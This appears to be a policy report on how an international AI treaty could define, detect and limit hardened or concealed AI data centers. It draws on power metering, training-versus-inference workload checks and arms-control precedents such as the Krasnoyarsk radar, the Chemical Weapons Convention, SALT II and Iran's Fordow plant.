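With help from utilities, inspectors could find quite small clusters. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro looked for illegal cannabis farms by comparing the electricity entering local lines with the amount recorded on customers' meters. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with cooling, and reports that the utility eventually cut electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall also considers an unregistered cluster of 2,048 H100s at a larger industrial or commercial site. Fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to plausibly hide such a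 cluster. If inspectors always recognized it, 329 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding it within two years.

These results assume that investigators can trust the meters. That assumption is realistic when a government is policing its own companies, but a government running a secret project could control what its utilities report. Under a treaty, rival governments would need access to each other's meters or would have to install their own at each other's sites.

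### Could meters or cooling equipment narrow the error?

A meter that records power over time gives more information than a single total. AI clusters run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when closed. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six with a nearly constant load. Records of power over time would therefore help distinguish a small AI cluster from an office. They would help less at the sizes that matter most for a limit on hardening, because cloud data centers, cryptocurrency mines and smelters also run around the clock.

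Faster measurements might distinguish training from inference. In conventional training, a site's power rises and falls about once a second as its chips calculate and then share results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that finds this rhythm with a meter taking at least two readings a second. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The paper also tests eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one defeated the method, and even with that disguise, the method caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

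The method has not been tested on measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar pattern of power use can trigger it. Training a commercial product would also trigger it, while automated research by finished models might not. Like any test of joint use, it works only once the site is running.

Cooling design is visible earlier. Closely packed chips give off a lot of heat, so extensive cooling around a compact building is a reason to look more closely. But a treaty that made cooling equipment part of the definition would leave obvious gaps. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centers can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips without obvious external fans, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Norway's Olivia, which is cooled with fjord water, would also be hard to assess by counting fans. Some chillers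 and substations are indoors, particularly in hot countries.

Scher and Thiergart recommend relying mainly on tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, and chips are closer than electricity to what the parties want to control. For a limit on hardening, chip records could show which large electricity users have the means to train a frontier model. They would not help with a building that has no chips yet, where the planned computing load may be the best evidence.

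## Can declared purpose or actual use identify the covered sites?

Tests based on size cover many sites that have never trained a frontier model. Drafters could cover only the sites that do, which would spare many ordinary businesses but miss strategic work. The same chips can train a model at night and serve customers by day. AI systems also now help to develop their successors, and running those systems is inference. A test based on actual use is also hard to apply during construction, because a builder decides how thick to make the walls before anyone can observe what the chips do.

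### The case for covering only training

A training run is a natural target for deterrence. It occupies a large cluster for weeks or months, and rivals can stop it before it produces the model they fear. An inference site may handle hospital records or customer service, and destroying it would hurt people who have nothing to do with a superintelligence project.

The exemption could be large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic leaned more toward R&D that year, spending $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. The inference figure is rougher because Epoch AI derived it from Anthropic's reported revenue and gross margin.

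Anthropic had access to about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it split that capacity the way it split its spending, about 470,000 of them ran finished models, enough to fill nearly five sites of 100,000 each. A rule that covered only training would exempt those sites if the company trained and ran its models in separate buildings. But the estimates cover whole companies and don't show what any one building does.

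The treaty would also have to define training. Developers run many experiments before the final run that produces a model, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. A rule that covered only sites "used to train a frontier model" could therefore exempt most of the computing used to develop one.

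### How far the two jobs overlap

To produce an answer, chips multiply the user's text, converted into numbers, by the model's weights. This takes about two operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word. In training, the chips do the same calculation and then work backward to find how each weight should change, which takes about six operations per weight for each token in total. Both jobs consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that is good at one is usually good at the other.

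Training and inference sites differ more in their networks than in their chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so even an inference site needs fast links within each group of chips that runs a copy. These groups exchange little data with one another because each handles different customers. Conventional training needs fast links between the groups as well. An inspector could look for those links, but a company may install them at an inference site to keep the option of training there, and methods such as DiLoCo reduce the need for them in training.

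Where the links exist, a site can switch uses through software alone. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Under a rule based on current use, a site run this way could become covered every evening and exempt every morning. At the speeds assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 87 days even if it trained for only eight hours a night.

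A site's purpose can also change with its tenant. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A landlord may honestly declare that a building is for cloud customers without knowing what the next customer will do there. Other sites have two purposes at once, such as the Yandex data centers, which were running both cloud services and AI work when Ukrainian drones hit them.

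### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the two jobs even harder to separate. A program or another model grades the model's attempts at a problem, and a group of chips adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The operator then sends the new weights to the machines that produce the attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Most of the work in this cycle can be inference, as it was in INTELLECT-2. An inspector who saw only the machines producing attempts would see a model answering questions, as a chatbot does.

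The flow of weights into a site is better evidence of its use. A site that serves customers needs new weights only when the company releases a model, perhaps every few weeks, while a site that produces attempts for reinforcement learning needs them throughout the training run. A treaty could therefore exempt inference sites on the condition that they change models infrequently and declare each change. Inspectors would need continuous access to check this, and the condition would irritate companies that update their products often.

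### Inference that speeds up AI research

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear an intelligence recursion, in which AI research becomes fully autonomous, more than any single training run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. They argue that even a tenfold overall speedup could fit a decade of AI development into a year.

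Running those copies is inference. If each copy fully used an eight-chip H100 server, the whole team would need 80,000 chips, which is below a threshold of 100,000. The true number could be much higher or lower, because a very large model may need several servers, while a single server can often run many copies. Either way, a site running the copies could truthfully declare that it only ran finished models.

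METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

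Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A rule that exempted inference would exempt the chips that run those agents.

Defenders of a training-only rule can fairly reply that somebody still has to train whatever model the AI researchers design. If rivals can disable every large training site, a fortified building full of AI researchers can produce ideas but no frontier model. That holds only while frontier training needs a large site. If doubling the speed of research raised the usual yearly gain from better algorithms from threefold to ninefold, a run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 next year. The researchers' ideas could then make it possible to train a frontier model at a site too small for the treaty to cover.

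Covering sites that "conduct AI research" would be a poor solution, because even cooperative investigators struggle to measure how much research AI systems do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic would presumably be even less willing to show that evidence to inspectors from a rival state.

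Anthropic's safety policy shows that a threshold for AI-driven research can be hard to apply consistently. The policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra notes that in a securities filing earlier the same week, the company stated only that it "may imminently meet" the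 threshold. Rival governments could certainly interpret such a rule differently, since even friendly experts and the company itself can.

None of this amounts to an intelligence recursion, because people still direct the research at Anthropic. But the change from assisted to autonomous research could happen without anyone adding hardware to the building.

### Declarations, design tests and workload checks

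A treaty could judge a site's purpose from three kinds of evidence, which become available at different times.

| Evidence | Earliest available | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Before construction | What the owner or government claims the site is for | It is easy to falsify |
| Design test | During construction | What the site could do | Most AI sites could do several things |
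| Workload check | Once the chips are running | What the chips did | The owner can change the work later |

Only a declaration or a design test can inform a decision about the walls. A declaration is useful because it commits a government to a claim that others can check, but it shouldn't be enough on its own to exempt a site. Under a design test, the owner would have to show that the site could not readily do the prohibited work, for example because its chips cannot train models or its groups of chips have very limited outside links.

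### What workload checks could establish

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors first confirm that the declared work is what the owner claims, then confirm that no chips are doing undeclared work. At a site that claims to run only inference, the owner would keep a record of every job. Inspectors would pick some of the jobs and rerun parts of them in a small data center that both sides trust. If the results matched, the inspectors would add up the computing that all the declared jobs required and compare it with what the site could have done over the same period.

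Scher and Thiergart describe similar accounting, whose value depends on how much computing remains unexplained. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the other 3.6 million would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training, but about a two-hundredth of a 10^27 FLOP frontier run. A 5% gap might therefore be acceptable for a limit that concerns only frontier projects, although over a year the unexplained computing would add up to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

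Baker and colleagues propose six ways to gather the evidence, each of which might eventually work without the others:

- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
- Network taps could intercept the data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs of activity.
- Whistleblower programs could encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
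- Intelligence agencies could collect evidence independently.

The methods that rely on people are closest to being ready for use, and Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as relatively simple and having ample precedent. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A few engineers could switch a site from inference to training, so there might be few potential whistleblowers.

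Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the technical methods they survey need years of research. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared. Engineers also have to build the trusted data centers, make tamper-proof enclosures for the equipment, and find ways to detect code or data designed to fool a partial rerun. A government also may not trust the features inside chips supplied by its rival's companies. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

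Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would require no access to anyone's code. By a rough calculation, a link of 0.1 gigabits per second can carry about 2 million words of text per second, far more than a group of 128 chips is likely to need to serve customers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, would take about 22 hours to pass through the same link. That would make conventional training between groups far too slow, along with reinforcement learning that needed fresh weights every few minutes. However, if the developer could compress its updates as heavily as the participants in Covenant-72B did, the transfer would take about nine minutes, so the cap might have to be lower.

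Such a cap would do almost nothing to stop automated AI research. AI researchers exchange text and code, which pass through the link as easily as a customer's questions. A cap could therefore support a claim that a site cannot help train a large model, but not that the site is strategically harmless.

Even perfect workload checks would leave a problem specific to a limit on hardening. Suppose a buried site is exempt because it runs only inference, and its government then expels the inspectors and starts training. Rivals would learn of the change at once but could do little about it, because the site would already be buried. American negotiators faced a similar problem over a radar in the 1980s.

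### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty worried about large radars because they were needed to aim interceptor missiles and took years to build. A government could secretly stockpile interceptors, but if it had no suitable radars, its rival would have years of warning before a nationwide defense was ready. Large radars were hard to restrict because they also had permitted uses, such as warning of an attack and tracking satellites. Phased-array radars, which steered their beams electronically, could track many objects at once and were particularly versatile.

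The negotiators dealt with this by combining criteria of location, size and purpose. Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* allowed each party to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border that faces outward can detect incoming missiles, but it is exposed to attack and badly placed to guide the defense of the interior.

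An accompanying document, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), sets the size limit. The product of a radar's average emitted power in watts and its antenna area in square meters could not exceed three million, so a radar with an antenna of 100 square meters could emit an average of 30,000 watts. Radars that the treaty permitted elsewhere could exceed the limit. Radars for tracking objects in outer space or for checking compliance as national technical means could also exceed it, and they could be located anywhere and face in any direction.

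That last exemption depended entirely on purpose. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It faced a distant border, so it would be illegal as an early-warning radar but legal as a space-tracking one. The Soviet government declared that it was for tracking satellites and manned spacecraft, as Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported.

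American officials looked at the radar's design instead. A January 1984 report to Congress, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1984), concluded that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty because of its location, orientation and capability. In the Washington Times article *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, Gertz described a classified analysis that concluded the radar could not track space launches.

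The public argument was more careful. President Ronald Reagan told Congress in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987) that the radar was "primarily designed" to detect and track ballistic missiles. Its coverage closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. Reagan acknowledged that all such radars could track large numbers of objects accurately, and that their usefulness for missile defense depended on where they were and which way they faced. By then the administration had dropped the qualifier "almost" and called the radar a clear violation.

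Soviet officials privately agreed. In a note of December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inland (Katayev (1986)). He added that the Americans had heard many explanations that the radar was for space and were disputing them.

The Soviet leadership nevertheless tried to bargain. In November 1987, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) complained in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* about American radars outside American territory, in Greenland and Britain. The United States described these as modernized versions of existing radars. The Soviet officials suggested that both sides mothball the disputed radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised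 not to leave the treaty for ten years.

In August 1988 the Soviets offered something close to a workload check. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov admitted that the radar was in the wrong place and proposed to disable everything except its space-tracking functions. Electronic or physical baffles would restrict the beam, and American inspectors could confirm the restriction. Karpov later suggested running the site jointly. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze separately proposed an international space center.

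The Americans insisted on demolition. According to their instructions, joint operation would not restore the "lead time protection" the treaty was meant to provide. Removing a baffle or sending the Americans home would take much less time than building a new radar. In December 1988 Reagan told Congress that the violation made it impossible to conclude new strategic arms agreements (Reagan Library (1988)).

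The Soviet Union had halted construction that October. A year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty and said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out. His admission came nearly six years after the first formal American finding.

### Applying the radar case to AI sites

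The Krasnoyarsk radar is a strong argument against exempting a fortified AI site based on its declared purpose. The space-tracking exemption had no condition that outsiders could check. The rule on location and orientation was much easier to check, because satellites could photograph the antenna years before anyone switched it on.

AI sites have no visible feature that reveals their purpose the way the direction of an antenna does for a radar. A training hall and an inference hall can look the same and contain the same chips, so a design test would have to rely on network limits or chip type, which satellites can't see. There would also be less time to resolve a dispute before a site was finished. The radar was still unfinished after five years of dispute, but the largest AI data centers take up to two years to build.

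The American objection about lead time applies here almost exactly. A fortified inference site under inspection resembles the radar with baffles, since its owner has accepted a restriction on use but kept the finished building. If the owner could reverse the restriction within hours, a rival who cared about warning time would have little reason to accept the exemption.

The radar negotiations also include a precedent for limiting the protection of a dual-use site. In July 1970 the American delegation said it would regard any increase in the air defenses around Soviet early-warning radars as inconsistent with an agreement, because the radars had "significant ABM potential". The statement was unilateral, and the treaty contained no such rule. But a limit on hardening would need the same argument, that protecting a site with a legitimate purpose can be dangerous because of what else the site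 could do.

### Purpose and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses purpose more successfully. Many deadly chemicals also have industrial uses. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Convention therefore treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless a party intends them for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes.

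This definition covers chemicals the drafters had never heard of. The nerve agent attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on any of the Convention's lists at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon because of its purpose. An equivalent clause for AI would still apply when companies introduced new chips or training methods.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on more than declared intentions. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets separate thresholds for which civilian plants a government must declare and which of those international inspectors may routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, and each party may hold no more than one metric ton of them in total. The limits for commercial chemicals are looser.

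| Group | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Schedule 2 chemicals | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 metric ton a year | 10 metric tons a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 metric tons a year | 200 metric tons a year |
| Most other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 metric tons a year | 200 metric tons a year |

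A plant below these thresholds can still violate the Convention if it makes weapons. The thresholds only direct inspectors toward the plants where diversion would matter most. They also apply to production expected in the coming year, so a government must declare a plant before that production starts.

The two-step structure would suit a register of AI sites. A treaty could require governments to declare sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, including planned ones, and to open those above 50,000 to inspection.

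The test of quantity only partly carries over from chemical weapons to AI, because a million AI chips have a plausible commercial explanation and a ton of sarin does not. Suppose a company declares that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents serves a chatbot, but its customers generate only enough work for 30,000. Inspectors could reasonably ask what the other 70,000 are for. The question would be less useful at a leading developer, which could attribute any amount of capacity to customers, experiments or expected growth.

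Chemical inspectors can also take samples and find traces of a banned substance after production has stopped. A chip switched from training a model to running one keeps no such evidence unless a trusted device has recorded its work. Chemical plants are also usually slower to convert, because operators may have to replace pipes, clean tanks and add protection for workers.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed that nobody may have chemical weapons. MAIM's supporters have not proposed a comparable ban on advanced AI, and governments disagree about which projects are destabilizing, so "purposes not prohibited" would have no settled meaning in an AI agreement. Drafters would first have to list the prohibited activities, and an entry such as "autonomous AI research" would again raise all the measurement problems that METR encountered.

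The Convention's thresholds, like MIRI's, can be low because they determine only who must file declarations and admit inspectors. The owner of a harmless chemical plant can still build it underground or with reinforced concrete, but a limit on hardening would take away that choice.

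## What should count as hardening or concealment?

Hardening should mean protection against ballistic missiles and against weapons that can reach buried targets. Concealment should mean hiding anything the other parties need to see to check compliance. If the treaty forbids only these features, mistakes about which sites to cover will matter less, because a bank or cloud company covered by accident will rarely want them. But some equipment stops both drones and missiles, and a few commercial operators now face missiles.

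### Sorting protective features by threat

| Threat | Typical features | Effect on a rival's ability to disable the site |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and storms | Sprinklers, separate compartments, storm-resistant roofs, spare power | Small: the site recovers faster from minor damage |
| Theft and break-ins | Fences, guards, vehicle barriers, strong doors, restricted networks | Blocks many forms of covert sabotage but not air attack |
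| Small drones | Sensors, jammers, protective panels around servers and cooling units | Stops the cheapest air attacks |
| Ballistic missiles | Fast interceptors, very thick roofs | Forces the rival to mount a much larger attack |
| Weapons that reach buried targets | Tens of meters of rock above the machines | Leaves few states able to destroy the site without nuclear weapons |

A limit that allowed the first three groups and forbade the last two would not affect most of the industry. Jones (2026) reports in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that operators have long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives, and that some install blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. Governments may soon require more security. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the president to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector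 and Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for it. A treaty that forbade ordinary security could put operators in breach of such rules.

Protection against theft is hard to allow under a limit on hardening because it also blocks covert forms of sabotage. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organization RAND, proposes buildings that would protect finished models from the most capable foreign intelligence services by using one-way data links, fixed software and few people with physical access. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls for an industry standard that would eventually reach a similar level of security, leaving saboteurs few ways into a site that met it.

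If many sites adopted such measures and added drone defenses, a rival that wanted to stop a project might have only missiles and bombs left. *Against racing to AGI* warns of this situation. Forbidding protection against theft would be worse, because criminals and terrorists could steal the models. A limit on hardening can therefore keep sites open to physical attack, but it can't ensure that rivals have a mild way to stop a project.

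### Drone defenses and missile defenses

Jammers and nets do nothing against a ballistic missile, but some interceptors work against several kinds of target. American and Russian negotiators faced this problem in the 1990s, when they tried to separate defenses against short-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, from defenses against long-range ones. Their 1997 agreement, which never took effect, allowed interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second, as long as neither side tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometers.

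A speed test could work for data centers too. Iran's propeller-driven attack drones fly at roughly 200 kilometers per hour, while a ballistic missile can arrive at several thousand. Cruise missiles are harder to classify because many fly at about the speed of an airliner, and some weapons that shoot down large drones also work against cruise missiles. A treaty that allowed those weapons would protect sites against one of the likelier means of attack, but a ban might leave operators with only jammers and sensors.

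National law also affects which defenses operators can use. In the United States, only certain government agencies may jam or shoot down drones, according to Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk*, while rules in the Middle East give private companies more freedom. A treaty that allowed drone defenses would change little for an American operator unless Congress changed the law or the government defended the site itself.

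A ban on interceptors at covered sites would leave a larger gap, because air defense batteries often protect a whole city or region. A data center inside that area is protected even if it has no interceptors of its own. The analyst Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, argues that Gulf states should bring data centers under the defenses that already protect their refineries and desalination plants. No government would give up the defense of its capital because a large AI site was nearby. The treaty could instead record the air defenses around each covered site when it takes effect and restrict later additions, but a government could say that any new battery was there to protect something else nearby.

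The line between drones and missiles also matches commercial needs less well than it did in early 2026. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles. An operator in Bahrain now has an ordinary business reason to want protection from the fourth group, but operators in most other countries still have little reason to pay for it.

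### The cost of protection

Most published cost estimates come from people who sell protection or whose argument depends on the answer.

| Protection | Estimate | Source of the estimate | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers | $5 million to $20 million per site | Collin Sloan, IronSite | Sells data center security |
| Advanced security in general | Up to 5% of construction cost | John Bekisz, Guidepost Solutions | Advises on data center security |
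| Perimeter walls or protection for servers | About 5% to 7% extra | Integrated Security Systems | Sells blast-proof panels |
| Counter-drone system | A few hundred thousand dollars to the "low millions" | Matt McCrann, formerly of DroneShield, and Eben Frankenberg, Echodyne | Echodyne sells radars to counter-drone companies |
| New underground bunker | Over $2,000 per square foot, twice the above-ground cost; more than three years to build | Larry Hall, Survival Condo | Sells bunkers |
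| Burying large AI data centers | Three to five times as long; spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | MAIM works better if burial is slow and expensive |

The 5% to 7% estimate does not cover burial or interceptors. Forbes cites a projection from the real estate company JLL that land, power and the building cost a total of about $12 million per megawatt. At that price, a 100-megawatt site costs $1.2 billion without chips, and 5% to 7% of that is $60 million to $84 million. Many companies could afford this, so protection in the first three groups may become common whether or not a treaty allows it.

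The estimates for burial are much further apart. Hendrycks and colleagues say, without giving a source, that it takes three to five times as long as building above ground. That could mean six to ten years for the largest AI data centers, which take up to two years above ground. Hall estimates more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data center, which implies a much shorter delay. Each estimate favors its source's interests, since Hall profits if bunkers look practical, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a stronger case if bunkers look impractical.

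Hall's figures may also describe a different kind of facility from the frontier sites that Hendrycks and Khoja discuss. Most of Hall's clients want less space than an average data center, and the price leaves out energy, cooling and servers, which Hendrycks and Khoja say make frontier sites hard to bury. The figures are therefore poor evidence about a gigawatt campus, though they are reasonable evidence about a bunker for a bank.

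A rough calculation suggests that cost alone would not stop a determined government from burying a site. A 1-gigawatt site would cost about $12 billion on JLL's figure, plus about $15 billion for racks of AI chips at Epoch AI's prices. If burial doubled the $12 billion, the total would rise from $27 billion to $39 billion, or by about 44%. At that rate, burial would add more than $100 billion only for a program of more than 8 gigawatts. Nobody has built a buried site of this size, however, so burial could multiply the $12 billion by well over two.

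Delay is probably the stronger deterrent. If the largest single site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a site planned to match the largest would have less than a third of its computing power after a one-year delay, and less than a hundredth after a four-year delay. The owner could recover some of the loss by installing newer chips.

Reusing an old bunker or mine avoids much of the delay. The cheapest facility Survival Condo has priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot, less than half Hall's price for a new one. A treaty that forbade only new excavation would favor countries with many disused mines and Cold War tunnels, so it would also need to cover moving AI chips into existing underground sites.

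Operators who gave up protection against missiles would have trouble insuring against them instead. Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher told Forbes that data center policies typically exclude war. Governments that agreed to a limit might therefore have to promise to compensate the owners of covered sites, especially those with no part in any strategic project.

### Measuring burial

Drafters could define burial by a physical measurement. For example, the treaty could forbid AI chips under more than five meters of rock, soil and concrete, which would still allow ordinary basements. Drafters could instead define burial by its result and forbid any site that can survive a particular weapon, but this would be harder to check, because engineers would have to share details of the structure and generals would have to share details of the weapon.

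The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) used measurements in this way. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop each other from replacing small missiles with larger ones, so they agreed not to enlarge the internal volume of a missile silo by more than 32%. A silo's volume limits how big the missile inside can be, though it doesn't reveal exactly which missile it is.

A depth limit would be cruder, because hard granite protects better than loose soil, and a thin layer of special concrete may protect as well as several meters of either. Under a five-meter limit, builders would look for the materials that gave the most protection within that depth. The drafters could set separate limits for different materials, but this would lead to longer arguments about samples and test methods.

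### SALT II's rule on concealment

SALT II also has the most detailed treaty language on concealment. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never approved it, but both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits.

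The basic rule resembles the one in the ABM Treaty, which barred both sides from using deliberate concealment measures that impeded verification by national technical means, but did not require them to change their current practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. An agreed statement defined deliberate measures as those carried out to impede verification, so a violation required both an intention to obstruct and an actual obstruction. An ordinary data center's roof would not be a violation, because it is built only to keep out the rain.

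Intentions are hard to prove, as a dispute over missile silos showed in the 1970s. American crews put prefabricated shelters over Minuteman silos while modernizing and strengthening the silos. The United States said the shelters kept out bad weather. The Soviet Union complained that they amounted to deliberate concealment, and in 1977 the United States cut their size by almost half. SALT II then barred both sides from covering silos with shelters that impeded verification. The rule did not mention intent, so a government could not justify such a shelter by saying it was there to keep out the weather.

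An AI treaty could treat construction sites the same way. A builder might have good reasons to put a temporary cover over a half-finished hall, but satellites could best measure the roof and the depth of the excavation during construction. The treaty could forbid covers that prevent those measurements, or require the builder to remove them on agreed dates.

The allowance for current practices would need more care than it did in 1979, because data center designs change every few years, faster than missile construction did. Officials in the UAE are already considering underground halls. If "current" meant industry practice at the time of a dispute, a state could make underground data centers lawful by making them common. Drafters would do better to fix a date and list the practices they want to allow, such as indoor cooling equipment in hot countries.

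### Trade secrets and unnamed tenants

Companies often plan data centers under code names, and landlords promise not to identify their customers. They mainly want to keep information from competitors, land speculators and local opponents. Under SALT II's general rule, this secrecy would usually be lawful, because nobody intends it to defeat verification. Under a rule based only on effect, whether it was lawful would depend on what the treaty limits.

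If the treaty counts sites under common control as one, the other parties need to know who controls the chips in each building, and an unnamed tenant could hide a violation. If it instead forbids burying any group of AI chips above a certain size, they need to know the depth and the number of chips but not the tenant's name. A narrow definition of hardening would therefore also protect more commercial secrets.

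SALT II applied a similar principle to secret data. During test flights, missiles radio technical measurements to the ground, and each side listened to the other's signals. The treaty let both sides encrypt these measurements unless doing so impeded verification. By the same reasoning, an AI company could encrypt its network traffic and keep its chip layouts and customer lists private, but would have to reveal whatever inspectors needed to check compliance with a particular article.

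That exception led to a dispute in 1984, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. Soviet officials asked which measurements the Americans needed, but the administration declined to say because the answer would have revealed what US intelligence services could do. An AI treaty could avoid a similar dispute by listing the required information in advance, such as each site's location, operator, outer dimensions, depth, planned computing load and chip count. Governments could exchange the list in confidence.

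Civilian cover is harder to fit into the rule, because satellites can see the building and only its connection to a strategic project is secret. SALT II is a partial precedent, since its ban on concealment extended to hiding the association between a missile and its launcher during testing. An AI treaty could likewise forbid a government from hiding its association with a site that works for it. Satellites would be little help in enforcing that rule, so the parties would depend on contracts, whistleblowers and intelligence.

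### Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow

Iran's Fordow uranium enrichment plant combined hardening with concealment and led to a long argument over when a state must declare a buried site. Iran built the plant about 20 kilometers north of Qom to hold roughly 3,000 centrifuges. Iran did not tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, about it until September 2009, when construction was well advanced.

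Iran's explanation resembled a company's case for a backup data center. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran wrote that it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" so that work would not stop, because its main plant at Natanz was under threat of attack. The inspectors confirmed that the building matched the design Iran had given them, but still had questions about its purpose. They also warned that the late declaration reduced their confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants.

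The legal dispute was about when Iran had to declare a plant. Under the original 1976 rule, it had to do so only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could finish the building and install every centrifuge first, as its government argued in *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* (Iran Watch). In 2003 Iran accepted a revised rule that required a declaration as soon as a state decided to build. It stopped applying the revised rule in March 2007, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA held that the revised rule still bound Iran. Acton (2009), a nuclear policy analyst, agreed and pointed out that Iran had not asked parliament to ratify the revision when it accepted the rule.

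Iran said it had started building the plant in the second half of 2007 and expected to operate it in 2011. Its declaration in 2009 was early under the old rule but about two years late under the revised one, even by Iran's own dates. A limit on hardening would need the stricter rule, for the same reason that the six months' notice in the Commerce Department's proposal would be too short.

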